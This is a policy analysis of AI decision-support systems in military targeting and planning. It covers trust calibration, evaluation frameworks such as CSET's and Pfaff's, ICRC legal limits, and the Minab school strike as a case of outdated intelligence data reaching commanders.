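# Trusting AI as a Partner in Military Decisions: How to Find, Test and Limit Its Weaknesses

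## What an AI decision partner is and what it means to trust one

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to turn large amounts of data into assessments, rankings or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces now use such systems to fuse intelligence, find possible targets and draft plans. Unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, these systems only inform a person, who makes the decision. "Decision partner" is a looser and more disputed term. It fits when officers treat the system as a contributor whose proposals shape what the commander considers, and not only as a source of data.

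### How a headquarters decides

A large military headquarters exists to help one person, the commander, make decisions. The staff has sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply, and it does most of the thinking before anything reaches the commander.

A military decision starts with intelligence. Analysts gather drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and reports from troops, and use them to build a picture of who is where. Some of this material is out of date and some is enemy deception, so the picture always contains guesses.

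Planners then use that picture and the mission from the next headquarters up to write several courses of action, which are possible plans for the commander to compare and choose from. One might be to cross the river at the northern bridge tonight, and another to feint there and cross in the south tomorrow. The staff play each plan through against the enemy's likely reactions and compare the results for time, losses, ammunition and danger to civilians. The commander picks one, changes one, or sends the planners back to try again.

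Targeting runs alongside planning. If the plan requires silencing the guns that cover the bridge, targeting staff find them, confirm that they are guns, check the location against a list of places nobody may strike, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A military lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer with the authority to accept that level of risk then approves or refuses the strike. This process can take days, but it takes minutes when the target is about to drive away.

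Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sees the demand for decision software in whole campaigns, where commanders have to combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions.

### From raw data to a recommendation

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates where the software fits into military decisions. In the example, analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in their area. The data it uses includes intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of vehicles hidden at a site, and social media posts in which people living nearby mention unusual military movement. None of these proves much alone. The software combines them and returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each.

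An analyst picks a target from the list and asks for strike options. The system generates courses of action that pair the available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence indicates that the target is getting ready to move. The analyst asks again, allowing only the forces already in position. The revised option includes a new estimate of civilian harm and a note that its munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and the military lawyer have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater danger to the people around it.

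The software in this story never decides anything, but the commander doesn't see the sites it ranked too low to notice or the plans it did not generate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Human staffs have always filtered options too, though a commander can ask a staff officer about the plans he discarded. The concern in the memo is pace and scale: the system produces recommendations faster than anyone under time pressure can independently verify them.

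The outputs in the example also differ in kind. "There are vehicles under netting at this site" is a description, "They will leave within the hour" is a prediction, and "Use this aircraft with this bomb" is a recommendation.

An analyst can check a description, at least in principle, by sending another drone to look. Predictions are harder to check, and CSET separates those that rest on physical laws from those about human behaviour. Physics gives a good account of where a shell will land. There are no accurate models of what the enemy will do next and little directly observed data, and some of the uncertainty will remain however good the software gets. The estimate of civilian harm combines both kinds of prediction, because it depends on the blast radius and on whether a family is at home, but a single number on a screen doesn't show them separately.

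A recommendation includes a judgement about what matters, which no sensor supplies. The strike options in the memo's example minimise risk to civilians and to friendly forces. Those aims can conflict. For example, a low, slow pass gives the pilot a better view of the building but also makes the pilot easier for gunners to hit. Any software that ranks the options has to weigh one risk against the other, and the commander may not know how much weight it gives each.

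### What is in use in 2026

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a platform, owned by the US government and developed by the software company Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

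Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven works, based on Palantir's public demonstrations. More than 150 data sources feed the platform. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which weapons platform and munition to use on each target, so the same product both describes the situation and recommends action. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

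Maven has spread fast, partly because of the war with Iran, in which US forces used it for targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Much of Maven's use is mundane. Marines, for example, now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, so the number of users doesn't show how many people take targeting advice from it.

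Maven also includes frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and are usually large language models built by commercial laboratories. One of these was Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused to remove limits on the model's use, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 5 October 2026 an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a report republished by MyJoyOnline.

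Most of what is known about Claude's replacement comes from Palantir. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models (whose parameters are public, so customers can run them themselves) such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that the change had no operational impact, though he was describing his own company's product. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the months it took to remove Claude show that such models are "not just plug and play".

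GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general chat service for the whole department. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. By then, more than 1.7 million people in a workforce of over 3 million had used it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the expansion as part of a push to take AI deeper into everyday military work. The new assistants handle unclassified material on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

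Target selection is not among those advertised uses. But a planner who asks the service to compare two supply routes is using it as a decision-support system. CSET warns that flexible tools like this, without well-defined uses, can confuse operators and lead to misuse. Units are also building their own tools on these platforms. One Pentagon team made an agent for spot reports, the short messages that tell a headquarters what someone has just seen, and cut the job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, its leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This also means that software words the facts in those reports before a commander reads them.

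Both Maven and GenAI.mil belong to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which in November 2026 became the Superintelligence Office but kept the same mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. NATO also acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

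### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday speech often blurs trustworthiness, trust and reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is the user's attitude, a willingness to rely on the system when being wrong would have bad consequences. Reliance is the user's behaviour, what they actually do with the output.

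People often have trust without reliance, or reliance without trust. A targeting officer with four minutes left may rely on a ranking she does not trust, because she has nothing else. Her colleague may trust the ranking completely and still not act on it, because his orders require a second source.

Trust requires something to be at risk. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) find that most definitions of trust include a sense of vulnerability. Traditional definitions also require a belief in the other party's goodwill. Current software has no intentions, good or bad, so some scholars think "trust" is the wrong word, and others argue that engineers should design AI for accountability instead. Balis and O'Neill adopt a less demanding definition, in which trust means having positive expectations about how the system will behave, without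 assuming anything about its motives.

The thinner notion of trust seems good enough for a ranked list of targets. But Balis and O'Neill point out that the party a commander trusts is likely to include the company behind the system, and companies do have motives. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about the company's motives.

A headquarters should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is on the task at hand. The standard account, John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, defines calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave good tools unused. Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific to particular functions and times or attaches to the machine as a whole. This matters a good deal for a platform like Maven.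 An officer who trusts it as a whole may extend confidence based on the vehicle detector to a language model's summary, or confidence in last month's language model to this month's.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Put the system's output on one side and the user's response on the other, and there are four possible results.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Good outcome: the advice helps | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
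| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error passes into the decision | Good outcome: the user catches the error |

Automation bias leads to over-reliance. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. The second problem is easy to forget. If the map shows no blue outline around a clinic, the user may accept that omission without noticing.

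Under-reliance often comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Only a pattern of such rejections can show aversion, because an officer may have had good reason to doubt any single recommendation at the time.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, expect operators to trust generative AI both too much and too little. Language models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which encourages operators to defer to them. But when testing is hurried and nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field.

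A user who accepts advice about as often as it is right may still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who accepts all of them makes 10 errors, all from over-reliance. A second officer knows the 90 per cent figure and so rejects 10 recommendations, but she cannot tell which ones are bad and picks them at random. On average she rejects 9 good recommendations and 1 bad one, and accepts the other 9 bad ones. She therefore makes 18 errors, compared with 10 for the officer who accepted everything. Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell bad recommendations from good ones, which requires time and a source of information other than the system.

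The count also gives all errors equal weight, although their consequences in war differ. Rejecting a correct target may let a missile launcher escape to fire on friendly troops, while accepting a wrong one may kill a family. Experiments are needed to establish how often people make each error, and under what pressure.

### Evaluating, assessing and assuring a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness that can cause the system to produce a wrong output, whether an enemy exploits it or ordinary conditions expose it. For example, an image-recognition model might tend to label farm machinery under netting as army trucks.

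Testers evaluate the vulnerability by collecting a few thousand images of netted machinery and netted trucks, in different seasons and light, and counting the wrong labels. They might find, for example, that the model mislabels 8 per cent of the machinery.

Assessing the vulnerability means judging the risk it creates. That risk also depends on how much netted machinery is in the area of operations, whether an analyst would spot the mistake before a strike, and who would be nearby if the analyst missed it. The same 8 per cent could be tolerable over empty desert but intolerable over farmland at harvest.

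Assuring an AI system means giving the officer who signs for its use good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable under stated conditions. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Kane and Chaudhry discuss, uses "assurance" more broadly, for ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law. Someone still has to show that the system has these qualities. For the netted machinery, the case might combine a rule that over farmland the model may nominate a vehicle only when a second sensor agrees, test results showing how many of the false trucks the second sensor catches, and a named person whose job is to notice when the harvest begins.

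## Choosing which decisions the AI may help with

The farmland rule for the vehicle detector only makes sense if someone has already written down what the detector is for. This must happen before any testing, because whether a model can be trusted depends on the task. The same model could be reliable enough to help an analyst decide where to send a drone next but far too unreliable to justify a strike.

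A role statement should specify the AI's output, the person who receives it, what that person may do with it and what they have to check first. "Supports targeting" includes none of these. "Ranks vehicles seen in daytime drone video, so that an imagery analyst can decide which to examine first" includes all but the last. Testers can also see from it that they need daytime drone video, imagery analysts and a measure of whether the important vehicles end up near the top.

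A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, wants the Pentagon to accredit AI models for specific uses instead of giving them blanket approval. Under his proposal, set out in The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a general-purpose model might coordinate the workflow, but narrower tools, each tested for its own function, would carry out the tasks.

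### Scope, data and the people using the system

CSET's framework is meant to help commanders decide whether a particular tool suits a particular job. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) presented an early version in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) expanded it in *AI for Military Decision-Making*. The framework has three parts: scope (what the system is and isn't for), data (whether the training data support the system's conclusions) and human-machine interaction (how operators understand the output, and what people and software can do as a team).

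An AI tool's scope is easiest to judge when it is narrow. One existing tool uses an image to work out which areas a sniper cannot see, and a commander can easily tell when that would be useful. Other developers have demonstrated an all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to unknowingly use such a product for tasks that nobody has validated it for.

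Which decisions the AI may help with also depends on who will read its output. A language model that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, who knows the area well enough to notice a missing indicator or an invented fact. The same summaries would be unsafe for a senior commander who lacks that background.

A change of setting can take a system out of scope even when the task stays the same. Researchers have trained models to find flooded buildings in overhead images, but a model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Changes over time can have the same effect. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

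Under the framework, predictions get extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physics and directly applicable data. The benchmark is weather, which people have observed for centuries and instruments measure constantly. Its physics is fairly well understood, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. By comparison, a system that predicts uprisings from social media has plenty of posts to learn from, but the people who post are not a fair sample of the population and may not do what they say. The number of actual uprisings it can learn from is in the hundreds at most. Simulated data can fill gaps for a missile because engineers can fire one and compare the result with the simulation, but nobody can check a simulation of a society this way.

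Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to illustrate the uncertainty that no software can remove. After enough tosses, you can be nearly certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but you still can't predict the next toss.

The 2024 version adds the suggestion that a screen describe past cases rather than make a prediction. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", it could say that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of the cases where analysts had seen the same indicators. This wording is better because it leaves the forecast to the reader, but the screen should also show the number of cases. If unrest followed in 9 cases out of 10, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

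The human part of the framework includes the organisation as well as the operator. Operators may be more willing to accept a wrong recommendation when a language model makes up a justification that matches what they expect. Meanwhile, the institution sees that the tool is fast and cuts the staff who used to check its output. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues cite reports that people extensively oversaw the output of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, before October 2023, but that policy changed afterwards. "We didn't go through them one by one," one source said. If that account is right, the policy change altered the systems' role without any change to the software.

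The framework has no pass marks, so two commanders could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to use the system. Its recommendations all concern people and organisations: setting criteria for deployment, qualifying operators, continuing to certify units, appointing a responsible AI officer and recording incidents. The deployment criteria matter most for deciding what role to give the system. They should cover time, place and context, and a commander should be able to withdraw the system when conditions change.

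Probasco and colleagues point out that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. Armed forces use them anyway, because they help people structure a decision and challenge the assumptions behind it. So it can be legitimate to use an unvalidated model to prompt debate about a decision, provided that people don't treat its output as settling the debate.

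### Where reliability stops being a good test

Most testing measures reliability, meaning how often the system gives accurate results under the conditions its makers expected. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, thinks this kind of testing suits some roles but not others. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts it for software that classifies objects, describes current conditions or summarises information. People can check the label "tank" against the sensor data and retrain the model if the label was wrong.

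Pfaff rejects outcomes as a test of plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. For example, the location of an enemy battery is a puzzle, while what the enemy commander will do if you attack it is a mystery.

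The longer monograph, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), gives an example of how a staff handles a mystery. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles that are too far apart for defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers suggest that this may be a feint, or that the vehicles may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then look for radio signals or supply movements that would fit one explanation better than the other. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning to the most plausible explanation, and it never guarantees that the explanation is true.

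Pfaff is right about plans, but he draws the line in the wrong place for many predictions. "They will leave within the hour" has a correct answer, which the staff will know in an hour. If a system attaches 70 per cent confidence to 200 such forecasts, testers can count whether about 140 came true. Weather forecasters can check their work in the same way. This method fails when the event is rare, when the enemy changes behaviour in response, or when the prediction depends on an action that the commander then decides not to take. Courses of action have the last problem almost by definition, because the commander carries out one plan and never sees how the others would have gone.

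Summaries are also harder to check than he suggests. Anyone can check a sentence in a summary against the report it came from, but to find out what the summary left out, someone has to read the reports, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

### Can anyone measure "fit"?

Pfaff proposes judging AI by its "fit" rather than by reliability alone. Fit is how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures suits the environment in which it operates. He cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that rarely fails. A better model could therefore make a headquarters perform worse, a problem that assessing fit could reveal but testing the model's accuracy alone would miss.

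Pfaff lists 13 metrics in three groups. Representational fit covers whether the system shows the relevant facts accurately and clearly, with its uncertainty visible. Inferential fit covers whether the explanations that people and software reach together are plausible, coherent, suited to the context and useful for action. Output and adaptive fit cover the decisions that follow and whether the staff and the system revise their picture of the situation as results come in.

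Some of this is measurable now. For spotting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real) with recall (the share of real items that the system flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an area contains 100 unusual formations and the system flags 120, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 67 per cent, recall is 80 per cent and F1 is about 0.73. Calculating F1 requires knowing which formations really were unusual, so the most measurable part of fit is in fact a test of reliability.

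Plausibility is a less reliable measure. Pfaff would have human operators score how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. Those operators have been looking at the system's map all week, so a high score could mean that the hypothesis is good or that the map has already swayed their judgment. Pfaff warns that trusting output because it matches experience can reinforce people's biases, and his metric is vulnerable to the same problem.

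He concedes that "action-guiding value", which compares a hypothesis with the commander's threshold for acting, may be subjective. For example, a commander who regards a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed opportunity should act only when she is more than 90 per cent sure, since at exactly 90 per cent the expected losses from acting and from waiting are equal. For a colleague who puts the ratio at four to one, the threshold is 80 per cent. A hypothesis that both consider 85 per cent likely would meet his threshold but not hers, even though the system is the same.

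Pfaff also admits that nobody can fully assess the quality of a decision until it has been carried out. He proposes scoring all the metrics again in every decision cycle and watching the trend. That could work for targeting, where a staff may go through many cycles in a week, but it is little help with a campaign plan, which a headquarters might write once. His standard also requires only that the fit be better than the competitor's, and a headquarters mostly has to fight to find out whether it is.

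Fit therefore describes well what to examine, but it is not yet a standard that a system could fail before it is used in war. Part of it could become one. For example, the organisers of an exercise could change the enemy's behaviour halfway through and time how long the staff and the software take to stop using the old explanation.

### Legal judgements that stay with people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, holds that people must make some judgements themselves, however well the software scores. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC states that international humanitarian law requires individuals to make legal determinations. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and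 they remain accountable for that judgement.

The main principles in targeting are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the ICRC says all three bind any use of force that involves AI. Distinction means separating combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Software can report a 93 per cent match with a certain type of truck, but someone has to decide whether that particular truck is a military objective at the time. Proportionality requires judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. Software can estimate that a strike would cause three deaths, but it cannot determine whether that is too many. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as choosing a different weapon, and a person has to decide whether those steps are enough.

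The ICRC would exclude some uses. It says AI decision-support systems must never be part of nuclear command and control, and must not produce target profiles that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It also wants only human authorities to decide whom to detain and for how long. It wants states' formal legal reviews to cover any of these systems that affect the use of weapons.

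A serious counterargument is that AI may help people obey the law, and the ICRC accepts much of it. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one source of information among several. Software could also help staff choose a less destructive weapon, gather public information about where civilians are in a city, or warn forces about a hospital's protective emblem. A commander who refused such help could cause more harm.

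Civilians benefit if analysts use the time AI saves for checking. But if the headquarters uses it for more strikes, each strike may get less thought, and the officer becomes what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC concludes more generally that these technologies often increase the risks to civilians.

The reply is strongest for tools that give people a reason to stop, such as a hospital detector. A false alarm from a hospital detector usually causes a delay, whereas one from a target detector may get someone killed. But if the hospital detector finds nothing, that doesn't prove there is no hospital, as with the clinic that had no blue outline on the map.

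### Four questions for assigning a role

The law leaves a wide range of jobs in which software may help. Four questions narrow it.

A decision is better suited to AI help if a person can check the output independently in the time available. A second look at the same blurred image is not an independent check, because it will often repeat the same mistake. Headquarters should calculate in advance how many outputs its staff can check. If three analysts each have eight hours a day for checking and each check takes half an hour, they can check 48 nominations a day. If the system produces 80, then 32 must wait or go forward unchecked, so the operating limits should cap the number that go forward at 48 a day.

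Whether AI should help with a decision depends partly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. A poor choice of supply route can make a convoy late, but the staff can choose another route the next day, while a strike can't be undone. The US Navy already ties permissions to risk with its Close-in Weapon System, a gun that protects ships from incoming missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and with a set procedure. Probasco and colleagues want similar rules for decision support. The harm can also extend beyond one target. An earlier CSET report warned that AI "applied to the wrong types of problems" could put bad information into decisions and cause inadvertent escalation, a danger that researchers also study by putting language models through simulated crises.

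Whether an AI should help with a decision depends partly on how far the situation differs from past data. This is a bigger problem in war than in most settings because the enemy tries to act in unfamiliar ways. The ICRC points out that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts and both sides adapt. Software can give a useful warning by counting how often new inputs fall outside what the model saw in training, but it will not catch an enemy who has learned to look normal.

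Jamming, a broken data link or a dispute with the supplier could leave operators without the AI system. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) works through a case in which operators rely on an AI-managed network of radars, cameras and microphones, and some of the sensors drop out. The operators' workload rises, they need extra time to get information from elsewhere, and the delay may lead to deaths or mission failure. The agency recommends training people to decide both with and without the network, under different combinations of failures, and often enough that they remain an effective backup.

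Withdrawing an AI system gets harder as staffs shrink. Pfaff cites an earlier CSET finding that AI let the fire support element of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. If the software fails, the extra people are no longer there to do the work, so the option to withdraw it is of very little use to a commander who cannot do without it.

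### Three uses compared

The table applies the four questions to three common uses. The limits are examples, and a real unit would set its own after testing.

| Use | Can someone check it in time? | How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it? | How far from past data? | If it is switched off | Role statement and operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | Yes for each claim, by opening the original. Omissions are much harder to find. | Usually minor and easy to correct, until someone acts on it. | Close for routine reports. Far for unfamiliar dialects or enemy deception. | Analysts read the originals and cover fewer of them. | Role: drafts summaries for analysts who know the area. Limits: every claim links to its source; analysts read a daily sample of originals in full; an analyst edits anything that goes to the commander. |
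| Ranking targets | Yes, if a separate source exists and nominations don't outrun the analysts. Low-ranked sites get little checking. | People may die, and nobody can undo it. | Close for known vehicles on familiar ground. Far once the enemy changes camouflage or tactics. | Staff build the list by hand and find fewer targets. | Role: orders possible military vehicles for analysts to examine. Limits: only tested sensors, terrain and seasons; a daily cap; a second source for each nomination; people make every legal judgement. |
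| Proposing courses of action | Partly. Staff can check distances, fuel and timings, but not how the enemy will react. | Possibly very bad. Easy to undo before orders go out, hard afterwards. | Far. Few past campaigns are comparable, and the enemy adapts. | Planners write the options themselves, if they have stayed in practice. | Role: adds options and objections after planners have drafted their own. Limits: no overall ranking or probability of success; assumptions listed; staff recheck all movement and supply figures. |

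Ranking targets is the most dangerous of the three uses, but it is easier to test than planning because testers can find out whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher. It therefore calls for strict limits rather than a ban. Someone should also check a random sample of the low-ranked sites, because otherwise nobody will learn what the system misses.

Almost no evidence supports a predicted chance of success for a plan that nobody has tried, against an enemy who will respond to it. Companies and officials have nonetheless proposed software that makes such forecasts, and some officers will find it too timid to use AI only to add options and raise objections. A commander with an hour to decide may also not want to wait while planners draft their own options first, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that software that goes first sets the options. An article in Military Strategy Magazine expresses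 doubt that language models in their current role are suitable for operational and strategic planning at all. Planners can still use them to add options and raise objections without settling that dispute, because rejecting a bad suggestion takes only a few minutes.

Units may be tempted to use the software beyond these roles once it is running. The ICRC recommends testing a system again whenever its intended use changes, and that use can change without any new code. If a unit bypasses the analysts and sends the ranked list straight to the officers who approve strikes, it has given the software a new, untested role.

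## How bad data reaches a commander: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while pupils and teachers were inside. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US targeting records still listed it as a military site. US forces had used the Maven Smart System to prepare their opening strikes. Minab has become the main case for studying how a wrong database entry can pass through software and staff to a commander who acts on it.

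### What is established and what is reported

The death toll is fairly well settled. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first gave a total of 168, but Minab's prosecutor lowered it to 156 in April after an investigation. His count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. The American outlet Drop Site News, whose reporter spoke to NPR for WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), also gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

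The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The US government at first denied striking the area, and President Trump claimed without evidence that Iran had done it. According to WBOI, NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US responsible. By June, the US had publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

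Much less is certain about what happened inside the targeting process. The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March and has not published it. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September 2026. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times also reported two of the failures, an analyst's missed note and computer systems that did not exchange data. The second report makes the account more credible, although both newsrooms may have relied on the same officials.

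Nobody outside the government can yet check that account against the inquiry. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. Advisers to the defence secretary have told staff that they plan to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could put off that deadline indefinitely by continuing to call the inquiry unfinished.

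### How to trace an error

Tracing an error means starting with the harm and working back through each person, database and piece of software that received, processed and passed on the information, to the last point where it was right.

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided munitions, not errant weapons, struck the school. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran also rejected the idea that the school was hit accidentally in an attack on the base next door. So the missiles hit the building US forces had aimed at, and the mistake was in what those forces believed the building to be, not in the missiles' guidance.

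For each remaining link, an investigator should write down the hazard, the sign, the safeguard and the safeguard's owner. The hazard is whatever could let an error in or let it through. The sign is something people could have observed at the time. The safeguard is the step that would have acted on that sign. Because people usually don't take responsibility for a safeguard assigned to everyone, its owner should be a particular person with the authority and time to carry it out.

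Another useful question is whether each safeguard would have kept the school off the target list by itself. Some of the Minab safeguards clearly would have, but others would have helped only if something else had already made someone suspicious.

### A record that had once been true

The Minab site had been part of a Guard Corps compound. The school later got its own walls and entrances, and a playground and sports markings appeared beside it. These changes were visible in satellite images years before the strike, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings, but the main intelligence database kept the old classification. That classification had once been correct, so the error could arise without anyone misreading an image.

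A confidence score can become misleading as the record behind it ages. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of military compounds pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, the chance that a given compound is still military is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. The analyst who wrote the original record may have been right to be 99 per cent sure. But if a screen still shows 99 per cent ten years later, that figure is the analyst's original confidence, with no adjustment for the record's age.

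The simplest remedy is to make each classification expire. The database would record when someone last looked at each site, and a site that hadn't been checked recently enough couldn't go on a strike list until someone looked again. This would very probably have saved the school, since the changes were plain in the imagery. The agency that keeps the database would have to recheck thousands of entries, most of which would turn out to be fine.

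An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting, which still contained the error.

No published account explains whether the analyst was supposed to tell anyone else, or whether anyone was supposed to read the notes. The answer would matter for blame, but we don't need it to trace how the bad data reached the commander. Two systems held different descriptions of the same place, and nothing alerted the people choosing targets to the difference. At Minab this happened through ordinary neglect, but an enemy with access to the database could create the same situation deliberately.

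### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that diplomatic negotiations had collapsed shortly beforehand and that staff had to assess and approve those targets within days. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials attributed the time pressure to the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault.

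Even a small error rate causes deaths when there are many targets. If 99 per cent of the records behind a list of 1,000 targets are right, about ten are wrong. A staff that checks 20 targets a day might catch most of the errors among them, but one that has to approve hundreds a day probably won't.

Even so, the hurry only partly explains the mistake. Analysts may have only minutes to check a missile launcher before it drives away, but a school stays where it is. The record had been wrong for years of peacetime, when anyone with the right access could have corrected it. The rush removed the last chances to notice the error, but the planners had some control over the pace. They could have struck the recently checked sites on the first day and held back those with old records until someone had rechecked them. A commander might object that the enemy would use the delay to empty the remaining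 sites. That is a real drawback, though a much smaller one when the target is a fixed building than when it is people or vehicles.

Nobody has said how many of the other targets were based on equally old records. Investigating only the strike that became a scandal can't show whether Minab was an isolated error or one of many. The Pentagon could find out by drawing 100 targets at random from the first day's list and checking the age and accuracy of each record. If none of the 100 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 30 sites on a list of 1,000.

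### What Maven did, and what staff thought it did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets in the Iran campaign and choose weapons for them. The Washington Post likewise reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Both accounts describe the campaign as a whole and don't show whether the software proposed the school or only sorted a list that already included it.

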